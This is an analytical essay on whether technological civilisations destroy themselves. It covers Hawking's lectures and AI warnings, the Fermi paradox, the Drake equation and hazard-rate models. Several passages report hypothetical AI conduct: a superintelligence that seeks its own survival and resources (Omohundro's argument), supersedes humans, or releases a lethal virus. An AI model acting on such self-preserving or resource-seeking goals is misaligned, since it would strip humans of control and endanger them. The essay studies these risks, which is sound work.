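# Does Intelligence Destroy Itself? Stephen Hawking's Argument, the Fermi Paradox and Artificial Intelligence

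## The claim that intelligence destroys itself, and the terms needed to judge it

The self-destruction claim is that a species intelligent enough to build powerful technology tends to wipe itself out with it sooner or later, through war, accident or carelessness. The physicist Stephen Hawking raised the possibility in a 1996 lecture, but astronomers had been arguing over it since about 1960, when they began to listen for radio signals from other stars and had to guess how long the senders would last. More recently the argument has turned to artificial intelligence (AI), as a technology that might destroy its makers and a kind of intelligence that might outlive them. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can learn how civilisations end from the fact that we have detected no signals, and whether an argument about living creatures also applies to machines.

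### Three strengths of the claim

Someone who says that intelligence destroys itself may mean that it can happen, that it usually happens, or that it almost always happens. If self-destruction is merely possible, perhaps 50 of 1,000 civilisations that reach roughly our level of technology destroy themselves, leaving 950. If it usually happens, perhaps 700 do, leaving 300. If it almost always happens, one or none survives. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real rates.

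Each version also needs a deadline, because any civilisation will end if one waits long enough. The hazard rate is the chance per year that disaster destroys a civilisation which has survived so far. If it stays at one in a thousand, about 370 of 1,000 civilisations survive after 1,000 years, so self-destruction has "usually" happened. After 10,000 years probably none survive, and it has "almost always" happened, though the yearly danger never changed. For claims about why we detect no other civilisations, the deadline that matters is the time a civilisation needs to settle enough places that no one disaster can reach them all. The astronomer Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, defends a claim of the strongest kind and gives it a deadline. He argues that almost all technical civilisations collapse after being detectable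 for only 100 to 200 years, because AI arrives before they have established themselves on other planets.

Evidence that self-destruction can happen does little to show that it almost always does. Suppose a biologist proves that an engineered virus could kill every human being. The proof would establish the weakest version of the claim, but such a virus could be possible whether 50 civilisations in 1,000 destroy themselves or 999 do, so it gives little help in choosing between those numbers. Finding that an actual civilisation, picked at random, had destroyed itself would be stronger evidence. The chance of that finding is 5 per cent if 50 in 1,000 destroy themselves and 99.9 per cent if 999 do, so it would favour the strongest version over the weakest by about twenty to one. It would still hardly separate "almost always" from "usually", where the chance is 70 per cent. Ten such findings in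 ten attempts would separate them better, since the chance of that result is 3 per cent if 700 in 1,000 destroy themselves and 99 per cent if 999 do. Nobody has made even one such finding, because the only technological civilisation we can study is our own, and it has not ended.

### Fermi's question

People take the strongest version seriously mainly because the sky looks empty. In the summer of 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi was having lunch at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, with Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, when he asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. For *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 Los Alamos report, Jones collected letters from the three surviving guests. Konopinski remembered Fermi joking on the walk to lunch about a *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men make off with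 New York's missing trash cans. The cartoon was published on 20 May 1950, which helped Jones date the lunch.

In his letter, York recalled Fermi estimating the chances of earthlike planets, of life, of humans and of lasting high technology, and concluding that visitors ought to have come long ago and many times over. Fermi then offered reasons why they had not: interstellar flight is impossible, or it is never worth the effort, or "technological civilization doesn't last long enough for it to happen". The last reason bears directly on self-destruction, and it may be as old as the question. But the evidence for that is York's memory after more than thirty years, and he told Jones that he was hazy about the last remarks and that Jones should probably discount them.

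The age of the Galaxy turns the question into a puzzle. Crawford (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that rocky planets in the Milky Way are on average about 7 billion years old. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. If life is common, and technology takes as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, then other technological species should on average have a head start of about 2.5 billion years. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between that expectation and the absence of any sign of them.

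Both halves of the name "Fermi paradox" are disputed. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traces the phrase to 1977 and the argument to Michael Hart, who wrote in 1975 that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist", and to Frank Tipler, who in 1980 added self-replicating machines as the colonists. On Gray's reading, Fermi doubted interstellar travel but never doubted that extraterrestrials exist. Gray also denies that there is a contradiction, because the argument rests on unproven premises, such as that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly and stay for millions of years. Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, answers that the history of the name has no bearing on the problem, which he defines more generally as the lack of any detectable trace of other civilisations, whether or not they have visited Earth. Gray seems right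 about the history, but Ćirković seems right that it doesn't affect the problem. The claim that intelligence destroys itself is one way to reject a premise of the paradox. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, lists the assumption that some civilisations have mastered interstellar travel, which would be false if every civilisation destroyed itself before doing so.

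### The Drake equation

The usual way to put numbers on the matter is an equation that went up on a blackboard on 1 November 1961, according to Science News' *The Drake Equation Turns 50*. The astronomer Frank Drake had devised it as the agenda for a meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, where about a dozen scientists and engineers discussed whether listening for alien signals was worth the trouble. It estimates *N*, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are detectable at one time:

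$$N = R_* \times f_p \times n_e \times f_l \times f_i \times f_c \times L$$

The SETI Institute's *Drake Equation*, an explanatory page from an organisation that searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, defines the seven factors, which in slightly plainer words are:

- *R\**: how many stars suitable for intelligent life form each year
- *f<sub>p</sub>*: the fraction of those stars that have planets
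- *n<sub>e</sub>*: the number of planets per system with conditions suitable for life
- *f<sub>l</sub>*: the fraction of those planets on which life appears
- *f<sub>i</sub>*: the fraction of living planets on which intelligence emerges
- *f<sub>c</sub>*: the fraction of civilisations whose technology gives detectable signs
- *L*: the average number of years for which they go on giving such signs

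Drake compared his calculation to counting the students at a university. If 1,000 arrive each year and each stays four years, there are 4,000 on campus. Multiplying the first six factors gives the number of new civilisations per year, and *L* is how long each one lasts. The Green Bank group guessed that about one new civilisation appears each year. At that rate, *N* is 10,000 if *L* is 10,000 years, and 200 if *L* is 200 years. Garrett uses a lower rate of one per century, so his *L* of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations in the Galaxy.

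A small *N* does not prove that civilisations are short-lived, because *N* also depends on how often they appear. If one appears every year and *L* is 100 years, *N* is 100. If one appears every million years and *L* is 100 million years, *N* is also 100. We could not distinguish these two galaxies by counting signals, although civilisations die young in only one of them. The astronomical factors are now fairly well known, but Garrett notes that biologists suggest values for the biological factors many orders of magnitude below those that astronomers often assume.

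*L* is also only an indirect measure of survival. As Prantzos stresses, it covers only the detectable phase, so a species that gives up radio and flourishes for another million years has a short *L*. *L* can also overstate survival. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Case for Technosignatures* that a collapse short of extinction may only interrupt the signs, because survivors can rebuild, and that machines can go on working after their makers have died. They add that a few very long lives may dominate the average. If 999 of the 1,000 imagined civilisations destroy themselves after 200 years and the remaining one lasts a billion, *L* is about a million years even though self-destruction is almost universal.

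### The Great Filter and technosignatures

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely improbable that lifeless matter leads to a lasting civilisation that spreads through space. The economist Hanson (1998) introduced the term in *The Great Filter*, which lists nine steps, from the right star system to a burst of colonisation, and places present-day humanity at step eight. The improbable step may therefore be behind us, such as the origin of life, or still ahead, with self-destruction as one possible reason that civilisations fail to complete it.

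Self-destruction alone would have to be nearly universal to explain why we see no other civilisations. Crawford calculates that if one civilisation arises each year, about ten billion have arisen over the Galaxy's history. If 999 in every 1,000 destroyed themselves, ten million survived. At Garrett's rate of one per century, there would still be about 100,000 survivors. On these assumptions, the Galaxy would not be empty even if civilisations "almost always" destroyed themselves, in the everyday sense of the words. Either self-destruction is closer to universal than that, or far fewer civilisations arise, or the survivors do nothing that we would notice.

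We would notice a technosignature, an observable trace of technology such as a narrow-band radio signal or the waste heat of very large structures. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) traces the word to a 2007 article by the astronomer Jill Tarter. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) distinguishes between technosignatures that stop without a constant supply of energy and those that are remains, which can outlast whoever built them.

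### Four endings that involve AI

Writers who connect AI with self-destruction often run together four endings that leave very different things behind.

In the most familiar of these scenarios, people destroy themselves and AI is one of their weapons. Garrett describes armed forces that hand real-time decisions to AI, which acts so fast that a conflict escalates far beyond what anyone intended and ends in nuclear war. This scenario adds a new weapon to the old self-destruction claim, and it does not require the AI to be especially clever.

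Replacement is the outcome in which AI removes or outlasts its makers and continues without them. The AI in these scenarios is usually a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Garrett imagines one that treats its makers as a drain on space and energy and releases a lethal virus. The makers cause their own end by building the AI, but intelligence continues.

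Joint destruction means that a civilisation and its AI systems end together. A war fought with AI will usually end this way if the machines depend on power stations and factories that people run. If machines that can maintain themselves survive the war, the result is replacement, even though people started the fighting. Joint destruction can also happen without violence. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, expects contraception to shrink intelligent species until they die out, while their machines remain tools and stop working soon afterwards. He also infers from the silence of the sky that machines never become conscious. This inference is much weaker, because the sky would be just as silent if no other civilisation had built machines.

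In machine self-destruction, a machine civilisation outlives its makers and then ends itself. The forum post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that many AIs might be unstable, for example because their goals contradict one another or stop making sense as the AIs learn more about the world. This is a conjecture about design faults, and the post does not estimate how common they would be.

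| Outcome | The makers | Their machines | What a distant observer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People destroy themselves with AI as a weapon | Dead | Usually stop for lack of upkeep | Silence, perhaps ruins |
| Replacement | Dead or outlasted | Carry on | Active machines, unless they stay at home or keep quiet |
| Joint destruction | Dead | Stop as well | Silence, perhaps ruins |
| Machine self-destruction | Already gone | Carry on, then end themselves | Silence, if the end comes before they spread |

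If AI replaces its makers, it becomes harder to use AI to explain why we see no other civilisations. The forum post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI") argues that an AI which had displaced its makers would itself expand, so we should see it or should already have fallen to it. Machines need no air or food and can wait out a long voyage, and Garrett himself writes that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well adapted to space. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, agrees that automation makes expansion cheaper and so strengthens the paradox, but he expects the expansion to consist of small probes and local industry that would be hard to spot, so it could be happening without our seeing it.

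The effect of machine self-destruction depends on when it happens. An AI that fails on its home planet leaves the same silence as a nuclear war. Once its copies have settled many star systems, a single failure can no longer remove them all. They would all disappear only if they shared a fault that destroyed each of them separately.

Even joint destruction may leave traces. Wright and colleagues suggest that solar collectors on an airless world could remain recognisable for perhaps hundreds of millions of years after their builders are gone. Crawford is less hopeful about the very largest structures, citing recent work by Lacki suggesting that swarms of collectors around a star may grind down into debris once nobody maintains them.

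## What Hawking said about intelligence, survival and AI

In a 1996 lecture, Stephen Hawking gave four possible reasons why no aliens have visited us. One was that intelligent life may destroy itself, which he hoped was false. His warnings about AI came later, between 2014 and his death in 2018. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both can end in human extinction, but their reasoning differs, and in the AI warnings something intelligent survives.

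### Three phases of evolution

The earlier argument comes from Hawking's *Life in the Universe* (1996), a public lecture that he introduced as speculation. He defined life broadly, as an ordered system that can sustain itself against the general tendency to disorder and can reproduce. This definition doesn't require a biological body, so he counted computer viruses as alive, and he remarked that the only form of life humans had created so far was purely destructive.

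He then divided the history of life into phases by how information passes from one generation to the next. For about three and a half billion years genes carried it, and natural selection kept the few useful copying errors. The second phase began roughly ten thousand years ago with written language. He called it "external transmission" because people now also hand down knowledge outside their bodies. He put the useful information in human genes at about a hundred million bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. A large national library holds about ten trillion bits, a hundred thousand times as much. He estimated that human genes change by about one useful bit a year, while each year's new books in English contain a hundred billion bits. He said most of that is garbage, but useful information still accumulates at least millions of times faster in books than in DNA.

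The danger comes from this difference in speed. Knowledge now builds up over 50 years or less, but the brain and its instincts change over hundreds of thousands of years, so people have modern weapons but still have the aggressive impulses of cave dwellers. Hawking argued that aggression had been an advantage until the present, because men who killed or subjugated others took their food and their women, but that it could now destroy the entire human race. He thought nuclear war was the most immediate danger, and also named the release of an engineered virus and an unstable greenhouse effect. The greenhouse effect fits his argument badly, because people burn coal and oil for heat and transport rather than out of aggression.

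In the third phase, living things design themselves. Hawking thought there was no time to wait for natural selection to make people more intelligent and better natured. He expected people to rewrite their own DNA, at first to repair single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis, and during the following century to alter intelligence and aggression. He thought governments would forbid this, but some people would do it anyway. Ordinary humans would be unable to compete with the improved ones and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant". If the improved humans managed to redesign themselves to remove the risk of self-destruction, they would probably spread to other stars.

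Even at the speed of light, a round trip to the nearest star would take at least 8 years, and one to the centre of the Galaxy about a hundred thousand. Hawking therefore suggested in the lecture that it would be easier to send machines, which could land on a planet, mine it for material, build more machines and send those on to further stars. By his definition, they would be a new form of life. They might eventually replace life based on DNA, and they too could redesign themselves.

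He then added that the self-designing phase, whether biological or mechanical, "may be unstable, and life may destroy itself, or get into a dead end". This is the outcome called machine self-destruction in the previous section, but Hawking did not explain why machines would destroy themselves. Caveman instincts could not be the direct cause, because a designed machine would not inherit them.

### Four reasons why nobody has visited

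Some planetary systems may have formed five billion years before ours, so Hawking asked why the Galaxy is not crawling with self-designing life. He offered four explanations:

1. Life hardly ever begins.
2. Life begins often enough but seldom evolves intelligence.
3. Intelligent life evolves, becomes unstable in the phase of external transmission, and destroys itself.
4. Intelligent life is out there, but it has overlooked us.

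Hawking had already given a reason to doubt that life begins only very rarely. Fossils show that it appeared within about 500 million years of the Earth becoming able to support it, though it could have taken 7 billion years and still left time for beings like us to evolve.

Hawking's best-known sentence on the subject, "It is not clear that intelligence has any long-term survival value", was meant to support the second explanation, that intelligence is rare. It follows his statement that evolution is probably a random process, with intelligence as only one of many possible outcomes, and precedes his remark that bacteria will live on if our actions wipe out everything else. People who quote the sentence alone as a prediction of self-destruction use it for a different purpose. It also supports the second explanation less well than he implied, because natural selection favours whatever helps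 an animal to breed now. Intelligence could therefore evolve often, even if it later destroys the species that have it.

Hawking had better evidence that intelligence is rare. Many-celled animals took two and a half billion years to evolve from single cells, a good part of the time available before the Sun dies. He guessed that a large asteroid or comet strikes the Earth every twenty million years on average, yet none had done so for about 70 million years. If impacts come at random at that rate, the chance of a gap that long is about 3 per cent, so most planets like ours would have lost their larger animals at least once in the same period.

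Hawking gave self-destruction only a few sentences. He called it a very pessimistic conclusion, hoped it wasn't true, and said he preferred the fourth explanation. His argument about aggression shows at most that our own species is in danger. Self-destruction would have to be nearly universal to explain why we see no other civilizations, and he did not say why the inhabitants of other planets should have evolved the same instincts.

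Twelve years later, in *NASA's 50th Anniversary Lecture By Professor Stephen Hawking* (2008), Hawking came closer to a general reason why intelligent species might destroy themselves. He said that a species able to send radio signals will also have the technology to make nuclear bombs, and so will be in danger of destroying itself before long. The physics of bombs is presumably the same everywhere, so any such species could build them, even if species differ in temperament. But he had dropped the idea that other civilisations have overlooked us, and of the three remaining explanations he favoured the rarity of intelligence. Because an extensive radio search had found nothing, he concluded that there were probably no civilisations at our stage within a few hundred light years.

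Hawking repeated the remark about survival value in slightly different words in 2008, and this time he linked it directly to self-destruction. He said that bacteria and insects will survive "even if our so-called intelligence leads us to destroy ourselves". The popular reading therefore has some basis in what he said in 2008, though not in the lecture that people usually quote.

### The warnings about AI

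Hawking's AI warnings begin in 2014 with *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article in the British newspaper The Independent that he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain. Machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they credited to Irving Good, who had set it out in 1965. Such machines might outwit financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons we cannot understand. They wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. They thought AI might also end war, disease and poverty. They complained that hardly anybody outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the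 risks.

That December an interviewer asked Hawking about his new communication system, which used a basic form of AI to suggest the words he might want next. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He said it would take off on its own, redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and supersede humans, who evolve too slowly to compete. When a newspaper revived the remark in 2023, the fact-checking site Snopes (2023) confirmed that it was his. The quoted remarks do not explain why a machine that had outpaced humans would harm them.

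Hawking explained the danger in October 2015, in written answers to Reddit users that Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI had complained that the press made Hawking sound like a believer in evil robots. Hawking agreed that the press misrepresented the matter and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He gave the example of a person in charge of a hydroelectric project, who does not hate ants but will drown them if there is an anthill in the valley. He argued that a superintelligence would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and people might be in the way.

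A biologist then objected that living species compete for territory and resources because billions of years of selection have favoured those that reproduce most, and that an AI with no such history might have no interest in reproducing or taking over. Hawking conceded that a designed mind could in principle have any goals. But he cited an argument by Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, that an extremely intelligent AI would probably want to survive and acquire resources whatever its final goal was, because both help achieve almost any goal. This would cause problems for the humans whose resources it took.

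In the same answers, Hawking said the critical point would come when AI became better than people at designing AI. After that, he wrote, machines might eventually exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails. He gave no date. AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would come, and he advised readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether it would happen in their lifetimes.

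Hawking stated most plainly that machines can equal us in *LCFI Launch* (2016), his speech at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. He believed that there is "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, so computers can in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. He also warned that AI could develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours. That sounds like the idea of an evil robot, which he had rejected a year before, unless "will" just means a set of goals. He said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that we do not yet know which.

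At the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, Hawking said in November 2017 that we cannot know whether AI will help us infinitely, ignore us or destroy us, according to The National's *AI could be 'worst event in the history of our civilisation'*. A critic, the programmer Rollo Carpenter, had said nearly the same thing in the BBC's 2014 article. Techsauce's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017) quotes the hopeful part of the talk, about undoing the damage of industrialisation and ending disease and poverty, which Hawking had taken almost unchanged from his Cambridge speech. Yet only a week earlier he had told *Wired* that he thought AI would eventually replace humans entirely, according to Detrick's *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill* (2017). He seems to have moved between predicting that AI would replace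 humans and warning that it might, and the warning is much easier to defend.

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, the book Hawking was working on when he died, came out in October 2018. The review *Stephen Hawking's final book* in Physics World says the publisher filled the gaps from his archive of speeches, interviews and essays, and the reviewer could not tell which sentences were new. The extracts in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) repeat, almost word for word, the ant comparison from 2015, the phrase "will of its own" from 2016 and the passage on superhumans from 1996. According to the same article, his preferred explanation for the lack of alien visitors was that humans have "overlooked" intelligent life elsewhere. In the 1996 lecture he said the opposite, that aliens had overlooked us, so the article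 may be a misreading. If the book repeats the 1996 explanation, he may have changed his mind again since 2008, or an editor may only have reused the older text.

One passage in the book is about people using AI as a weapon. Hawking wanted to stop an arms race in autonomous weapons before it began, and asked what would happen if these weapons suffered something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. This danger belongs with his older worry about nuclear war, because people would still be fighting each other.

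### Two arguments with different endings

The argument of 1996 about self-destruction, which can be called the aggression argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection gave our species aggressive instincts.
2. Instincts change far more slowly than technology.
3. Technology now allows aggression to kill everyone.
4. So our species is in danger of destroying itself, unless it alters its instincts or spreads beyond the Earth.

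Hawking never wrote out the AI argument in one place, but his statements from 2014 to 2016 supply each step:

1. Machines can match human intelligence and exceed it.
2. Once machines are better than people at designing AI, they will redesign themselves ever faster.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. Biological evolution is too slow for humans to keep up.
5. So machines will supersede humans.

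Both arguments depend on the slowness of biological evolution. In the aggression argument, our instincts have not adapted to our weapons, and we destroy ourselves, leaving ruins and bacteria. In the AI argument, machines improve faster than we can evolve and replace us, which could happen even to a peaceful species. The machines would still be running and, if they are anything like those in Hawking's own lecture, travelling to other stars. They would probably leave signs we could detect, which is a difficulty for anyone who, like Garrett, brings Hawking's warning into a discussion of the Fermi paradox.

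Hawking's 1996 lecture anticipated his AI argument in its passage about genetically improved humans. These humans improve themselves "at an ever-increasing rate", and ordinary people, unable to compete, die out or become unimportant. By 2014 Hawking had replaced the superhumans with machines. The earlier passage weakens the fourth premise, because in 1996 he expected people to escape slow evolution within a century by editing their own genes. He needed to add that AI would arrive first, or that machines would improve faster than edited humans. The second is plausible, because a heritable change to human genes takes about twenty years to produce an adult, while a programmer can alter software in an afternoon.

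The other premises are also open to doubt. Even if machines can in theory match human intelligence, we can't infer when they will, or whether the methods of 2014 would be enough. Redesign goes "ever faster" only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, and it may slow down if improvements get harder to find. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect competition for resources, but competition need not end in extinction, and engineers may be able to build systems whose goals agree with ours. Hawking thought that building such systems was worth decades of research, so he cannot have regarded the third premise as certain. Observations of present AI systems, which he did not live to see, bear on all of these premises.

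### Leaving the Earth

Hawking's remedy for self-destruction was to settle other worlds. In the 2008 lecture he thought people could have a base on the Moon within 30 years, reach Mars in 50 and explore the moons of the outer planets in 200. He made travel to other stars an aim for the next 200 to 500 years. He also proposed building a Moon base by 2020 and landing people on Mars by 2025, but nobody achieved either goal. Hawking said that if the human race is to last another million years, it will have to go where nobody has gone before. He thought this was worth a quarter of a per cent of the world's income.

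*Survival of human race depends on colonising planets and end of aggression* (IBTimes UK) reports Hawking's remarks at the Science Museum in London. He said the human failing he would most like to correct was aggression, and the quality he would most like to magnify was empathy. He warned that a major nuclear war would end civilisation and perhaps the human race, and described space as "life insurance".

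The book contains his bleakest dated forecast. Physics World quotes him as thinking it "almost inevitable" that a nuclear confrontation or an environmental catastrophe will cripple the Earth within the next 1,000 years. If "almost inevitable" means a 95 per cent chance, spread evenly over the period, the hazard rate is about 0.3 per cent a year. The chance of such a catastrophe is then about 14 per cent over the 50 years he had allowed for reaching Mars, and 45 per cent over the 200 he had allowed for the outer moons. But in the extracts from the World Economic Forum, he expected that "our ingenious race" would have found a way off the Earth by then and would survive, though most other species probably would not.

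Settling space protects people against a disaster confined to one planet. It does not change their instincts, and colonists could take aggression and weapons with them, but a war on Earth would no longer kill everyone. It offers much less protection against AI. On Hawking's account, machines can travel between the stars more easily than people can, so a superintelligence seeking resources could follow the colonists or arrive before them. For AI, he recommended research into making machines beneficial, starting long before anyone switches on the first strong AI.

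### Replies at the time

The BBC printed a reply from Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, beside the interview. He believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". He said computing power and algorithms were still far from sufficient for full AI, though he expected it within a few decades. He did not deny that a machine might exceed our intelligence, but he thought nobody could know what would follow, and he bet on a good result. Carpenter therefore disagreed more with Hawking's confidence than with his premises. By 2017 Hawking was making the point about uncertainty himself, in Carpenter's words.

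Other academics were divided. Ingram, writing for Imperial College London, presented Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher there, as one of many with a less pessimistic outlook. An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, sided with Hawking and cited a 1967 warning by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, that the dangers of very intelligent machines were serious and should be considered in advance. Solomonoff expected people to go suddenly, in perhaps a month, from having no practical experience of serious machine intelligence to having a very intelligent machine.

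The same article raised a danger that does not require superintelligence. People already hand responsibility to computers in air traffic control, guided missiles and share trading, and a hidden fault can do great damage before anybody finds it. The teacher on Reddit had similarly argued that the real trouble with AI is that any complex program behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016) reports that another speaker at the Cambridge launch saw the danger in AI's limitations and in people's uncritical use of it. A society could suffer both from the failures these critics feared and from the machines Hawking feared, which succeed at their tasks. Only Hawking's fear leads to machines replacing people, because a faulty system that brought down the power grid would lose its own power supply.

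### The weight of a physicist's word

Some commentators asked why anyone should listen to a cosmologist on AI. The Independent introduced some of Hawking's Reddit answers by granting that AI was not his area of expertise, though he had a knack for getting people to listen. *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) asked whether fame can stand in for deep knowledge. It was published by Mind Matters, an outlet of the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design. The article quoted the science writer Michael Brooks, who found the book's observations on AI "curiously prosaic".

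The complaint is fair for only some of the premises. A physicist is well qualified to judge whether any law of nature reserves intelligence for brains, how long a journey to another star must take, and what a nuclear weapon can do. He has no special authority on whether aggression helped our ancestors survive, how often evolution produces intelligence, or what goals an advanced program would have. On AI, Hawking mostly passed on other people's arguments, which he credited to Good and Omohundro, and readers can judge those arguments without reference to him. The 2014 article has more expert backing than the BBC interview because Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, also signed it.

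Hawking's many warnings repeat one another, so they don't count as separate pieces of evidence. He reused sentences from the 2014 article in the Cambridge speech, sentences from that speech in the Lisbon speech, and nearly all of them in the book. He also didn't choose self-destruction as the explanation for the lack of any sign of other civilisations in either his 1996 or his 2008 lecture. In 1996 he preferred to think that they had overlooked us, and in 2008 that intelligence is rare.

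## Theoretical models of why a technological species might destroy itself

Hawking traced the danger of self-destruction to human aggression, which other species may not share. Theorists have looked for causes that would apply to any technological species, and four recur in their work. Destructive power may grow faster than the restraint of those who hold it. Smaller and smaller groups may become able to do enormous harm. Those who act cautiously may lose out to competitors who don't, and growth may ruin the planet that supports it. Any of these could make the hazard rate high, but whether a civilisation is doomed depends on how that rate changes over time.

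### The arithmetic of survival

If *h(t)* is the hazard rate *t* years from now, the chance of surviving to year *T* is

$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

The chance of survival falls exponentially with the sum of the yearly hazards. At a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year, the sum reaches 1 after a century, which leaves a 37 per cent chance of survival. After a thousand years, the sum is 10 and the chance is about 0.005 per cent. A lower constant hazard slows this decline but does not stop it.

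If the rate instead starts at 1 per cent and declines smoothly, halving every century, its total over all future time is only 1.44, and about 24 per cent of civilisations survive indefinitely.

A slower fall in the hazard rate may not be enough to prevent eventual destruction. Suppose the rate halves in the first 100 years, takes another 200 to halve again, then 400, and so on. The rate keeps shrinking, but the cumulative hazard grows without limit. In this case, 9 per cent of civilisations survive 1,000 years, 1 per cent survive 10,000 and 0.01 per cent survive a million. Destruction is inevitable only if the hazard rate does not fall fast enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite.

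The slower pattern resembles Lindy's law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on societal collapse, traces the idea from the careers of television comedians to whole civilisations, but warns that it cannot predict when any given society will collapse. In the example above, a civilisation that has survived for 900 years has an even chance of lasting another 1,000.

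The average risk among surviving civilisations can also fall without any of them becoming safer. Suppose half of all civilisations have a constant 1 per cent risk of destroying themselves each year, and the other half 0.01 per cent. After 1,000 years nearly all the higher-risk ones are gone, and the average annual risk among the survivors has dropped from about 0.5 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Anyone who claims that civilisations almost always destroy themselves therefore has to show that even the most careful ones do.

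### Von Hoerner's five fates

The German radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner made one of the first numerical estimates of how long civilisations last, in a 1961 article in the journal *Science*. According to Time's *Science* column, he argued that planets suitable for life may be fairly common among the stars. He listed five possible fates for a technical civilisation and guessed how likely each was and how long the technical phase would last in each case. Multiplying the two guesses gives each fate's contribution to the average lifetime.

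| Fate | Chance | Lifetime (years) | Share of the average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life on the planet | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Destruction of higher life only | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| Physical or spiritual degeneration | 15% | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| No limit | 0% | – | 0 |

The average is about 6,500 years. The 65 per cent of these civilisations that destroy themselves within about a century contribute only 23 years to that average. If none destroyed themselves and the next two fates kept their relative proportions, the average would rise to about 18,600 years, less than three times as much.

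The zero in the last row matters more, because giving 1 per cent of civilisations a lifetime of a million years would have added 10,000 years to the average. Von Hoerner had no observations to support the zero or any of the other chances. Humanity has already outlasted the 30 years he assigned to his largest group, though a single case can't show that the guess was wrong.

Losing interest in science and technology would end a civilisation's detectable phase but not the species. In a later essay, von Hoerner wrote that the present dominance of science and technology is probably one link in a long chain, and that other interests will surpass it.

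### A million people who could end civilisation

Von Hoerner guessed the lifetimes directly. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, derived them from two quantities. *E* is the number of people, groups or governments that control a means of ending civilisation, and *P* is the chance per year that any one of them uses it, deliberately or by accident. Civilisation ends the first time this happens, where "ends" means that it can no longer communicate across interstellar space. The chance of lasting *y* years is

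$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

When *P* is small, this amounts to a constant hazard rate of *E* × *P*. The half-life, the time by which half of all civilisations have ended, is about 0.7/(*EP*) years.

For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. He expects biotechnology to raise it enormously. Microbes copy themselves, so an attacker needs no missiles or heavy industry, and every society wants the underlying techniques because they cure disease. To gauge how many people might acquire the skill, he searched the medical database PubMed for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of which appeared on five or more articles. He also imagined a future in which a million hospital workers engineer viruses every working day to treat cancer patients.

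With a million such actors, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilisation, the combined risk is one in a thousand a year, and half of civilisations would end within about 700 years. After 56,000 years, only one in 10<sup>24</sup> would still be communicating, and Sotos notes that the visible universe contains about 10<sup>24</sup> stars. He proposes biotechnology as a possible Great Filter.

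The result depends heavily on *P*, which nobody has measured. At one in a billion, which Sotos calls optimistic, the half-life is 700 years. At one in a million it would be about eight months, and at one in a trillion, 700,000 years. The number of actors, *E*, matters just as much. If it grew by 1 per cent a year, the half-life of 700 years would shrink to about 210. To keep the hazard constant, *P* would have to fall as fast as *E* rises.

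The figure of one in 10<sup>24</sup> also requires every civilisation to face the same hazard. If one in a thousand were a thousand times safer than the rest, about 95 per cent of these safer ones would still be communicating after 56,000 years, so roughly one in 1,000 of all civilisations would survive that long. Sotos writes that letting *P* vary around its average would only shorten lifetimes. This is right for variation between people in the same civilisation, because a single person determined to end it is enough, but variation between civilisations has the opposite effect.

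He assumes that the actors are independent of one another, which real people seldom are. If attacks tended to come in groups of ten, for example because the same war or movement inspired them, a tenth as many years would be fatal for the same average *P*, and the half-life would be about 7,000 years.

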